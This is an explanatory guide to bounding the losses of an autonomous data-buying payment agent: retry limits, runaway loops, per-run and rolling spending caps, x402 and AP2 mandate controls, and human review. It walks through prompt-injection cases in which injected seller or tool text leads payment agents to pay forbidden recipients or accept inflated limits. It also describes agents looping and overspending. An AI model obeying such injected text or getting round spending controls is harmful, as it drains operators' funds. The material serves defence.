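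Some of these retries are invisible to the model. Li tested a common default in which the software retries a failed request up to three times. This cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the model could check. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends no more than two or three retries in total, all made by one layer of the software. For a paying agent, that layer should be the payment code that holds the key, with automatic retries turned off everywhere else.

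The cost of running the model can also grow quickly. The program resends the transcript on every call, so the operator pays for the early text again and again. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens

Only 400,000 of those tokens are new. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the run would cost about $121. If the data-buying agent took four steps for each of 50 prices in an hour, it would reach 200 steps and spend about $121 on the model to buy $5 of data. If the program started a new transcript for each price, the same work would take 1 million tokens and cost $3. These figures leave out the model's replies and the discounts that some providers give for repeated text.

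### Loops in which nothing fails

A limit on retries doesn't stop a loop in which every call succeeds. Suppose the data-buying agent has to find the correct price for a product, and its two sellers disagree by a cent. It buys both prices again, gets the same two answers, and decides to check once more. Every payment buys real data and every step seems reasonable, but buying more data from these sellers will never show which price is correct.

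Two agents can also keep each other talking. One asks for clarification, the other replies with a question, and neither has the authority to end the conversation. The two agents in Anthropic's office shop talked for hours without an error or attacker causing it. AWS's *Reasoning and execution cost optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that coordination between agents multiplies the cost of their reasoning.

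Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* is a first-hand account of an agent that ran unsupervised for 37 days. The agent recorded its repetitive posting as a mistake to avoid, but didn't apply the correction to everything it did later on the same site. The program's stagnation check measured only whether the agent was active, so it counted repetition as progress. The agent stopped when its subscription to the model ran out.

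### The $47,000 story

The best-known example of a runaway agent is a loop that supposedly cost $47,000. It exists in at least two versions that don't match.

In one reported case, four agents were researching market data when two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days, supposedly running up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, lists weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent such losses. It warns that the account is promotional and that its claims for the product haven't been independently validated. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy and mentions only two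 agents.

In the other version, tianpan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance*, a single agent added information to customer records. When the outside service couldn't match a record, the agent changed its request slightly and tried again. It supposedly made 2.3 million calls, costing $47,312.40. The account says the loop lasted six hours, but later says it ran through the weekend.

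These could be two real incidents that happened to cost about the same, but an operator should treat both as unverified. A June 2026 freeCodeCamp tutorial presents the four-agent version as fact, but repetition doesn't make either story more reliable. The tutorial also includes a claim that another loop cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, and a range that wide is unlikely to come from an actual bill.

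First-hand evidence is less dramatic. Zheng and colleagues collected problem reports from the users and developers of 12 agent toolkits. The reports included tools that ran again after a restart, emails sent twice and repeated charges. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that its tools could run again and said the problem would be hard to fix. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports a two-week experiment in which 20 researchers tested agents with access to email, chat and files, and saw failures that included uncontrolled use of resources. These problems occur in real software, but nobody has good figures for how often they happen or what they usually cost.

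In both versions of the $47,000 story, the bills arrived after the event, which is a risk for the data-buying agent too. Its wallet limits its losses through x402 to $5,000, but a model provider that charges by monthly invoice could bill the operator for much more.

### A budget for each run

A monthly cap is a poor way to stop a runaway agent. Microsoft points out that the cap works from a total that is known only after the expensive run has finished. Its TokenOps software instead sets a budget for each run, meaning everything the agents do for one task, and enforces it while the run is in progress:

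1. Every model call carries the run's identifier, even if another agent makes the call.
2. A shared ledger adds up the cost.
3. At about 80% of the budget, the software switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has.
4. If the next call could exceed the budget, the software shortens the reply it allows or refuses the call.
5. At the limit, the software halts the run until an operator resumes it.

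Ordinary code makes all these decisions. An early version had a bug that would be easy to repeat. Two agents on the same run each kept a separate count of spending, so together they could spend $4 from a $2 budget. The shared ledger fixed this.

In 27 trials, Microsoft found that its TokenOps software cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 without controls to $0.014. The share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%. The test was small, Microsoft was testing its own software, and the results don't show that the cheaper runs gave correct answers. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't determine whether the money was well spent.

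Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*. It recommends setting separate budgets for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day, and having code outside the loop check them before every call. It also recommends limiting the number of tool calls, and slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget instead of stopping it abruptly. Slowing down makes sense when the day's workload is heavy, but an agent caught in a runaway loop should be stopped.

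TokenOps counts what the model costs. A paying agent's ledger also has to include its purchases, or the agent could stay within its model budget while spending all the money in its wallet.

### Settings for the data-buying agent

The number of attempts should depend on the error. These settings would suit the 50 hourly prices:

| Reply | What the code does | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or general server error (code 500) | Retries with the same key. If the seller doesn't accept keys, it checks the seller's records and stops if the outcome is still unclear | 3 |
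| Temporarily unavailable (503) or too many requests (429) | Waits as long as the server asks, then retries with the same key | 3 |
| Badly formed request (400) | Corrects the request and sends it with a new key | 2 |
| Permanent refusal, such as an unknown product | Stops and reports it | 1 |
| x402 asks for payment again (402) | Resends the same authorisation, and checks the blockchain before signing another | 3 |
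| Payment confirmed, but no usable data | Records a failed delivery and doesn't pay again | 1 |

Each delay between attempts should be longer than the last, as in the pseudocode, which waits 30 seconds and then five minutes. These delays are short enough for hourly prices. Google recommends adding a random time to each delay so that many programs don't all retry at once and overload a recovering server.

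Google also suggests limiting retries across the whole program, and gives 60 a minute as an example for a server. Ten an hour would be enough here. If the keys failed and the seller charged for every attempt, the agent could lose $15 an hour by making three attempts for each of 50 prices. With a limit of 10 retries an hour, it would make at most 60 payments and lose $6.

Each price should get its own run. A normal run takes four steps and costs about $0.06 for the model, using the earlier figures. The operator could limit each run to eight steps, $0.25 for the model and $0.12 for the data. The step limit stops a run that takes many cheap steps, and the budget stops one that takes a few very expensive steps. If every run reached its limits, an hour would cost $18.50 instead of the usual $8. Tighter limits would save money in a bad hour, but they would also stop more purchases that only needed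 an extra step or two.

The last setting checks whether the agent is making progress. Anhaia suggests having code compare each tool call with earlier ones and stop the run at the second identical call, or the third for tools that often repeat. This takes little compute, but it misses a repeated call if the model changes a word. Microsoft compares the results as well as the calls, and tells the agent to try a different approach before halting it.

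For an agent that buys things, it's better to measure the result the operator wants. The code could stop all buying whenever the agent spends $1 without bringing another product's price up to date. It should count products rather than files received, because otherwise an agent that kept buying the same two conflicting prices would seem to be making progress. In the $180-an-hour loop, this rule would stop the agent after 10 payments, or about 20 seconds.

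## Setting spending limits the model cannot change

Retry limits and progress checks deal with faults the operator has foreseen. A spending policy sets rules on the amount, payee, rate and purpose of payments, which code or a payment provider enforces outside the model. The policy has to work even when the fault is new or an attacker is choosing the payments.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* takes the same position. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it relies on the conditions in the mandate to keep the worst loss "strictly bounded" even when an attacker has steered the agent towards a bad purchase. Operators can plan this way with or without AP2. They should assume that the agent will one day try to spend as much as it can, and set that limit in advance.

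### Why a limit in the prompt is not enough

Code that counts payments and halts the agent can enforce a spending limit even if the model doesn't follow it. An instruction such as "never spend more than $300 a day" is less reliable. The model would usually follow it, but it can misread or lose the instruction, or accept a seller's explanation of why it doesn't apply today. For this reason, *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes a formal system for limiting what agents use, treats budgets in prompts as best-effort.

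*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same attacks, which came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool. Contestants tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to send money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one set-up, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, ordinary code first checked each request against a list of allowed recipients and limits.

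Under the policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in 0 of 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a payment to an allowed recipient, so the check wasn't refusing everything. The zero is unsurprising, since code can easily compare a recipient with a list, but it shows that the attackers' arguments had no effect on the check.

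The overall failure rate of 140 in 76,842 is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker who finds a technique that works will use it again. Most of the failures came from one technique, a message made to look as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed those full conversations, the technique worked in 111 of 1,441 runs, or about 8%, and on seven of the 14 models.

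Uchibeke works at APort, whose policy system the study tested. The runs contained only attacks, so they can't show how many legitimate payments the check would block.

### The most the agent can lose

The maximum loss is the smallest of three amounts:

- the balance the agent can reach
- the total that the period cap allows before someone stops the agent
- the payment cap × the payment rate × the time until someone stops the agent

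Suppose the data-buying agent can pay up to $5 at a time, 20 times a minute, and nobody looks at it for ten hours:

$5 × 20 payments a minute × 600 minutes = $60,000

The agent can lose at most the $5,000 in the wallet, and it could lose all of it in 50 minutes. With a cap of $300 in any 24 hours, an agent spending at the same rate would reach the cap in three minutes and have to stop.

This works only if the cap is rolling, meaning that the code adds up the previous 24 hours' spending before each payment. A calendar-day cap resets at midnight, so an agent that went wrong at 11 p.m. could spend $300 before midnight and another $300 after. A rolling cap also counts the agent's ordinary spending. If the agent had spent its usual $200 over the previous 24 hours, a thief could take only $100 at first. As older purchases dropped out of the total, the thief could take more, for a total of about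 $183 after ten hours.

A period cap allows more spending as time passes. Over a 60-hour weekend, the rolling cap would allow $900. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, University of Notre Dame, 2026) calculates the total a recurring permission allows by multiplying its amount by the number of periods it touches. By that method, a permission to spend $300 per calendar day allows $9,000 over 30 days. The same permission lasting only from noon one day to noon the next allows $600, because it touches two calendar days.

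The operator also has to use realistic numbers in the formula. The reachable balance includes automatic top-ups and any other account the agent can draw on. The time runs until payments stop, which may be long after the first alarm. The formula leaves out what the operator pays for the model, so that expense needs its own budget for each run.

### What each control stops and misses

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
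|---|---|---|
| Separate prefunded wallet | Losses larger than its balance | Automatic top-ups and access to other wallets |
| Payment cap | A single very large payment | Many small payments |
| Period cap | Continued overspending | Bad purchases within the cap |
| Allowlist of payees | Payments to strangers | Bad or needless purchases from approved sellers |
| Purpose limits | Products that aren't on the list, or come too often | Listed products that nobody needs any more |
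| Expiry | Use of an old permission | Misuse before it expires |
| Credentials kept from the model | Theft of the wallet's key or card details | Bad payments that the model requests in the normal way |

A separate wallet is the simplest control. The data-buying agent spends $200 a day, so it doesn't need access to $5,000. The operator could give it $600, enough for three days, and keep the other $4,400 in a wallet with a different key. Someone then has to top up the agent's wallet by hand every few days, and the agent will stop buying if they forget.

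Mistakes with units can make any cap useless. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies the maximum for one purchase as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that rule is 100.50. The total budget is set separately, with a number such as 1000.00, apparently in dollars. An operator who entered 30000 for a $300 budget, expecting cents, might authorise $30,000. In USDC's units, $300 would be 300000000. The safest course is to test each limit with payments just below and just above it before the agent can spend real money.

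A period cap also blocks any purchase that comes after the budget is spent, regardless of its value. *APEX* (2026) reports that a payment policy for API purchases cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, in an experiment. The cap worked, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the policy blocked those that went over budget. If a faulty loop used up the data-buying agent's $300 early in the morning, the cap would block useful purchases for most of the day. A smaller hourly cap would leave some money for later.

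Caps for individual sellers can add up to more than the operator intended. With three sellers and a cap of $100 a day each, the agent can spend $300 a day. If someone adds a fourth seller, it can spend $400 a day, even though none of the existing caps has changed. The payment provider Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before an operator can add a payee to a rule with individual caps. It also requires one before an operator can swap one payee for another, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

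An allowlist can only limit where the money goes. In one part of Uchibeke's test, the policy allowed documented payments to a single recipient. Of 1,293 attack messages, 809 led all 14 models to make a payment, and every payment went to that recipient. The policy permitted these payments, and Uchibeke doesn't try to judge whether they were justified. The code should also compare the whole address, because an attacker can create one with the same first and last few characters as an approved seller's.

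Purpose limits are harder to enforce at the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible. Rules that need judgement, such as whether a seller suits a particular task, often have to stay in other software and may need a person. The data-buying agent's product list and schedule cover part of its purpose, but the payment code can enforce them only if it sees the agent's request, because the payment itself doesn't identify the item.

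### Permissions that outlive their expiry date

An expiry date may not mean what the operator thinks. You et al. tested a case in which the operator allowed a payment of $285.09 to one seller within about 46 hours. The wallet signed a permit, which lets someone withdraw tokens. The permit's payee, amount, token and expiry date all matched the operator's conditions.

However, the date was only a deadline for registering the permit with the token's contract. The researchers registered it immediately, then used it 30 days after the operator's authorisation had expired. They could also send the money to an attacker's address, because a permit names who may withdraw the tokens but doesn't restrict where that party sends them.

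The study generated 2,130 signed permissions of various kinds and ran 62,979 sequences of actions against them on local copies of the relevant contracts. Of these permissions, 1,680 let someone make a transfer that the operator's conditions forbade, including 265 that had passed both an address allowlist and a check of the displayed details, including the expiry date. The researchers' own checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

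The researchers wrote both the checker and the main set of attacks, so both could have the same blind spot. To guard against this, they ran a tool that built its own attack sequences on a sample of 71 permissions, and it broke none that Closure had accepted. They deliberately included many kinds of mistake, so the numbers don't measure how common flawed permissions are in real wallets.

You et al. conclude that a permission must name the recipient, cap the total, and have an expiry that limits when the money can move. The usual x402 authorisation for USDC can meet all three conditions because it fixes the recipient and amount, can be used only once, and is valid only for a set time. Permits and ordinary token approvals cannot meet all three, whatever values the operator enters, so the payment code should reject requests to sign them.

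If a retry makes the code sign a second authorisation while the first is still valid, both should count towards the cap until the first has expired and the blockchain shows no transfer from it.

An x402 facilitator won't catch most of these errors, because it checks the payment against the seller's own requirements. In tests by You and colleagues, the facilitator's checks applied to 780 unauthorised payments. They accepted 690 when the seller wrote the requirements, and 120 when the requirements were based on the operator's conditions.

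### Keeping credentials and rules away from the model

The policy needs the same protection as the wallet's private key. If the agent can edit the policy, it has no more force than an instruction in the prompt. A separate payment service could hold both and handle a purchase like this:

1. The model asks for a product from a named seller, such as "product 17 from seller A". It doesn't supply an address.
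2. The service looks up the seller's address and the expected price in its own list.
3. It gets the seller's quote and compares it with the list and the policy.
4. It reserves the money, signs the payment with a key that only it can read, and sends it.
5. It returns the data to the agent, or tells it which rule blocked the purchase.

This also limits what a hostile router can do. It can't replace the seller's address, because the model's request doesn't contain one. It could still change the request to a different approved product or seller. The service should run under a separate account from the agent, and preferably on a separate machine, especially if the agent can write and run code.

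*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, requires a person to authorise any policy change that gives the agent more freedom, in some cases with a fingerprint or similar check. Changes that only tighten the limits are much less risky, so the operator could let monitoring code make them.

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a free Python tool that intercepts x402 payments before the agent's program signs them. It can limit the size of each payment, total spending over a rolling 24 hours, and spending per website. It also removes personal information from payment requests, blocks duplicates, and records every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. If the filter for personal information crashes, the tool blocks the payment.

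The tool has limitations for an unattended agent. It wraps the standard payment software inside the agent's own program, so an agent that can run code on that machine might be able to bypass it. By default, it keeps its list of past payments in one program's memory. Several programs can share a database instead, but if the database stops responding, each falls back on its own memory and recognises only duplicates of its own payments. The main experiments measured how well Stantchev's filter finds personal information, so they provide little evidence about the spending limits.

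### Ten workers sharing one budget

Suppose the operator runs ten copies of the agent to buy data faster, and $5 remains under the daily cap. If all ten check the total at the same moment, each sees $5 remaining and makes a $5 purchase. Together they spend $50, even though each copy followed the rule.

The error happens between reading the total and updating it. *AESP* prevents it by checking the budget and reserving the money as one step, during which the program handles no other request. Programmers call such a step atomic. The first worker's reservation reduces the remaining budget to zero, and the code then refuses the other nine:

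```
as one atomic step:
    if amount is not a positive number: refuse
    if spent + reserved + amount > cap: refuse
    reserved = reserved + amount

send the payment

if it went through:         move the amount from reserved to spent
if it certainly did not:    release the reservation
if nobody can tell yet:     keep the reservation
```

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, draws the same distinction between a check that sets nothing aside and a reservation that sets aside the maximum cost before an action starts. If the outcome stays unclear and the system has no better figure, it counts the maximum as spent. For the data-buying agent, a payment that times out should keep counting towards the cap until the code has established what happened. A total that includes only completed payments, like the daily figure in *APEX*, could let too many payments through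 while others are still in progress.

*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents exceeded their budgets, includes a test for this fault. Three workers share a budget of 60 units, and each must reserve 31 before starting. A correct program lets one worker proceed and refuses the other two. Operators could run the same test on their own payment code with a few dollars.

Another solution is to divide the money in advance. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts each worker's allowance from the budget of the agent that assigned the work, so the agents can't spend the same money twice. Ten workers would get $0.50 each from the remaining $5. They wouldn't need a shared total, but one might run out while another had money left over. An early version accepted negative allowances, and subtracting one increased the assigning agent's budget. The developers fixed this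 in the next version.

A budget written into a permission doesn't track total spending either. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, a budget of 50 cents caps only that permission, and the software checking it doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. If the data-buying agent issued ten such permissions, its workers could spend $5, and only a separate shared ledger would show the total.

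### Whether AP2's conditions bound the loss

AP2's mandates can express most of these controls, with conditions for payees, the amount of each purchase, dates, repeat purchases and a total budget. Whether a mandate caps the loss depends on who fills it in and who enforces it.

Only one of AP2's two sample agents, the one for unattended purchases, sets any conditions. Louck and colleagues found that when the list of conditions is empty, AP2's own software finds no violations and lets every purchase pass. An operator who started from the other sample could therefore have no limit on any purchase, even though every signature was valid.

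The total budget is also harder to enforce than the limit on one purchase. According to AP2, whoever checks it has to keep a running total of everything bought under the same mandate. FARIGATE, a small vendor of software that checks agents' payments, records AP2's budget and recurrence conditions but does not yet enforce them. If a mandate had a $1,000 budget and a $40 limit per purchase, such a system would enforce only the $40 limit.

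The rule against reusing an open mandate has a similar weakness. AP2's security document relies on the shopping agent to obey the rule, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but the document doesn't require them to. If nobody else checked, an agent could use a mandate for one $40 licence to buy ten for $400. The operator should ask the payment provider which of these checks it performs.

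Louck and colleagues also tested how much the conditions help when someone does enforce them. They took attacks that had succeeded against 27 models and applied AP2's checks for payees and amounts:

| What the attack did | Successful attacks | Result of AP2's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to another payee | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| Raised the price | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price blocked all of them |
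| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The ceiling allowed all of them |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling blocked all of them, but a generous one let them through |

The conditions therefore limit how much money the agent can spend, if someone sets them and every company enforces them. They don't prevent bad purchases below the limit. With a payment cap of $5, the data-buying agent could switch from the $0.10 feed to the unnecessary $0.14 feed and still pass every check.

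### A-VIP, a defence that checks the cart

Louck and colleagues designed a further defence called AP2 Verified-Intent Protection, or A-VIP. It relies mainly on ordinary code, without a model call for each purchase, and adds a check at three points:

- **Looking up the means of payment.** In AP2's sample software, the agent gives the wallet an email address, which injected text can replace with another customer's. Under A-VIP, the agent gives only its session number. The wallet works out who the user is and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one seller.
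- **Filling the cart.** The software saves each product and price when the seller displays them. It later rejects a cart if it contains anything else, if a price, quantity or total is wrong, or if the money would go to a different seller.
- **Choosing the product.** If the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request, and the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm.

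The cart checks blocked all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and raised no false alarms. They would also catch the added items that AP2's amount ceiling missed. But they blocked none of the 68 carts based on false facts, which matched the sellers' listings. A-VIP could only flag those carts for confirmation, and it flagged all 68 because the promoted product always cost more.

The confirmation rule also interrupted legitimate purchases. The researchers tested 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP asked for confirmation on all 16 requests without a stated budget and on none of the eight with one. The researchers argue that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. But the rule accepts a stated budget as approval, so a seller could presumably promote a more expensive product within that budget. The rule also misses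 an inferior product at the same price.

When nobody is available to confirm a purchase, the agent's code must either refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Refusing makes sense for the data-buying agent, which buys the same products every day. Its code can refuse any price above the ceiling without deciding whether the seller is lying.

### When the agent writes its own limits

A mandate can also contain the wrong limits from the start. AP2 has the shopping agent draft the conditions, which the user then reviews and signs. In an August 2026 analysis of AP2 v0.2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, show how a dishonest seller could take advantage of this:

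1. A user asks for one camera, for no more than $50, and plans to leave the agent to buy it.
2. The agent's developers have changed the prompt of a sub-agent that compares the draft conditions with the request. It now accepts differences that the context seems to explain.
3. The seller's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
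4. The seller's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the mandate and leaves out the condition on payees.
5. The approval screen shows the $80 ceiling and the missing restriction as room for checkout costs. The sub-agent has given no warning, so the user signs.
6. The seller charges $80 for the camera, and the purchase meets every condition.

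The attack works only with the faulty prompt, and the user can notice the $80 before signing. After that, AP2's checks enforce the seller's limit instead of the user's. Aviv and colleagues recommend moving the comparison into fixed code outside the model and never letting a seller's text raise a limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above what the user asked for. An operator can avoid most of the problem by writing the limits personally and letting the agent work only within them.

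The analysis lists 48 threats and rates eight as High in at least one kind of deployment. In one of the eight, an attacker uses a web address that differs from the real one by a single character to make the agent fall back on AP2 v0.1, which lacks newer protections against replayed payments. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card writes a low risk score into an unprotected field of the payment, so the payment companies skip the extra identity check.

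No complete public AP2 system was available, so the researchers attacked one they had built. Their demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but don't measure how often they would succeed against a real payment company. One person assigned the original severity ratings. Eight other experts then scored a sample of 25 threats using the same method, and 111 of their 120 ratings gave the same severity level. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for these threats in an operator's code. At its best settings, it found between 50% and 100% of the threats that applied, depending on the system's design, so a clean result doesn't prove that a system is safe.

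### A complete spending policy

The following policy would suit the data-buying agent, which makes about 2,000 payments a day to four sellers. The separate payment service enforces all of it.

```
CHANGES TO THIS POLICY
  Loosen a rule:       operator only, with a security key
  Tighten a rule:      operator or monitoring code
  Agent:               may read the policy, cannot edit it
  End date:            31 March, unless the operator renews it

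MONEY WITHIN REACH
  Wallet:              at most $600, in USDC on Base
  Reserve:             $4,400 in another wallet, with a different key
  Top-ups:             by hand, never automatic
  Unexpected tokens:   frozen until a person checks them
  Model charges:       separate prepaid account, with a budget for each run

AMOUNTS (include reservations and unresolved payments)
  One payment:         $0.25 (250000 in USDC units)
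  Rate:                5 payments a minute
  Any 60 minutes:      $15
  Any 24 hours:        $300
  Each seller:         $100 in any 24 hours

PAYEES
  Allowed:             sellers A, B, C and D, matched by full address
  New seller:          operator adds it; the overall caps stay the same

PURPOSE
  Products:            only those on the operator's list
  Frequency:           one purchase per product per scheduled time
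  Price:               no more than 20% above the listed price

SIGNATURES
  Allowed:             single-use USDC payments, fixed payee and amount
  Expiry:              10 minutes after signing
  Forbidden:           permits, token approvals and all other transfers
  Private key:         readable only by the payment service

PROBLEMS
  Rule broken:         refuse, and tell the agent which rule
  Outcome unclear:     keep the money reserved; do not sign again
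  Ledger unavailable:  refuse all payments
```

The ten-minute expiry leaves enough time for the three attempts in the earlier retry settings. The hourly cap is nearly twice the normal $8.33 an hour, so the agent can catch up after a short interruption.

If nobody looked at the agent for ten hours, the different limits would allow these amounts:

| Limit | Calculation | Most it allows |
|---|---|---|
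| Balance | Wallet only | $600 |
| Payment cap and rate | $0.25 × 5 × 600 minutes | $750 |
| 24-hour cap | $300 once | $300 |
| Hourly cap | $15 × 10 hours | $150 |

The agent could therefore lose at most $150 overnight, compared with $5,000 under the original settings. Over a 60-hour weekend, the hourly and 24-hour caps would each allow $900, so the most it could lose would be the $600 balance.

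The operator will have to adjust the policy when a seller raises its prices or the business needs more data, and purchases will sometimes stop until someone does. An approved seller could still collect up to $100 a day for bad data at the usual price, so the operator also needs the delivery checks.

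## Choosing which payments a person reviews

Spending limits cap how much the agent can lose, but a bad payment below the limits still goes through. A human reviewer could catch some of these. The operator has to decide which payments are worth reviewing, and whether to review them before or after the money goes out.

### Five ways to involve a person

Suppose a careful review takes 30 seconds. For the data-buying agent's 2,000 payments a day, that comes to 16.7 hours. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, the operator would pay $500 a day to check $200 of purchases. The alternatives take much less time, but each misses something:

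| Design | Person's time per day | Delay | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 16.7 hours | Until someone looks, which could be all night | Any error visible on the screen | Errors a tired reviewer doesn't notice |
| Approve exceptions (3% of payments) | 30 minutes | Only for the payments held | New payees and unusual amounts | Bad payments that look normal |
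| Approve a plan or budget | A few minutes per plan | Only before the plan starts | Wrong instructions and excessive budgets | Anything that goes wrong later |
| Delay each payment so a person can cancel it | As long as the person keeps watch | The same wait for every payment | Whatever someone notices in time | Everything while nobody is watching |
| Check a random 2% afterwards | 20 minutes | None | Faults that affect many payments | Most one-off losses |

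A person who signs AP2's open mandate, or a list of 50 products with a price ceiling, is approving a plan. People may review plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. The difference may also be because plans contain more to disagree with.

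An agent carrying out a long plan can pause along the way for a person to confirm its work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster when the agent paused at points chosen by the researchers' model than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses. The model minimises time and assumes that a person can go back and redo the failed steps. When a payment can't be reversed, it makes more sense for the agent to pause just before the money goes out, even if that takes longer.

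*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a short countdown, or cancellation window, for actions that a person can undo. An x402 payment is final, so the countdown would have to run before the payment code signs anything. A ten-minute wait would be acceptable for hourly prices if the seller's quote lasts that long. But if the payment goes ahead unless someone objects, the window gives no protection at night, so the code should refuse an unusual payment unless someone approves it.

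Checking afterwards is good at finding repeated faults. If 20 of the day's 2,000 payments are bad, a random sample of 40 has about a 33% chance of including at least one, and repeating this daily for a week raises the chance to 94%. If only one payment is bad, the day's sample has a 2% chance of including it. The false-fact attack described earlier moved 500 purchases a day to an unnecessary $0.14 feed. About 10 of those purchases would appear in each day's sample, and the reviewer could then compare the saved page with another source. Many operators skip this step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

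The data-buying agent's operator could combine three of these designs by approving the plan once, reviewing exceptions as they arise, and checking a sample every day. Reviewing the exceptions and the sample would take 50 minutes a day.

### Which payments to hold

The strict policy in the previous section refuses any payment that is above $0.25 or goes to a seller that isn't on the list. If the agent sometimes needs to use a new seller or make a larger purchase, the payment service could hold those payments for a person to review instead of refusing them. If 3% of 2,000 payments are large or go to a new seller, the person has 60 to review.

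A rule based only on the amount is easy to get past. If the code held only payments above $4, which is 40 times the usual amount, the $3 fake licence from the Zscaler test would go through. A rule that holds the first payment to any new payee would catch it, whatever the amount.

A thief can get around any threshold on single amounts by splitting a payment. They can take $300 in 100 payments of $3, or in 3,000 payments of ten cents if the threshold is lower. The code therefore has to add up payments before comparing them with a limit. It also needs one combined total for payments to all new payees, because a thief can use many addresses.

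*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general problem. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

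For the data-buying agent, the code could hold a payment if:

- the payee is new, or its address has changed
- it would take the last 24 hours' payments to one seller more than 50% above that seller's usual total
- it would take payments to all sellers added in the past week above $5
- the price is more than 20% above the listed price
- it commits the operator to later payments, as a subscription does.

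These rules can't catch a needless purchase from a familiar seller at its normal price, so the operator also needs the random sample. Adding more rules would also take more of the reviewer's time. False alarms from the router study's filter for unusual tool calls, for example, would add 67 minutes a day.

### How often reviewers catch a bad request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

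Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

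Anthropic was promoting the automated check as a product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator would. Even so, the testers caught less as a session went on, and someone who reviewed 60 held payments in one sitting would be well into the range where they caught very little. Spreading the payments over three sittings of 20 would be safer.

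Other studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and human review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what approving them would do.

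Yan tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only the actions that a model escalated, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. When the agent asked about an unwanted action, the first group approved it 40% of the time, the second 46% and the third 67%. Depending on the group, 35% to 61% approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 32% to 61% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

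The people who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so they mostly postponed the decision. The third group's 67% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because its members saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. No real money was involved, and some people may have decided they wanted the insurance. Still, all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an operator can't measure safety by that feeling. It's better to decide as much as possible in advance and keep "ask" for the few cases where a person will have something to add.

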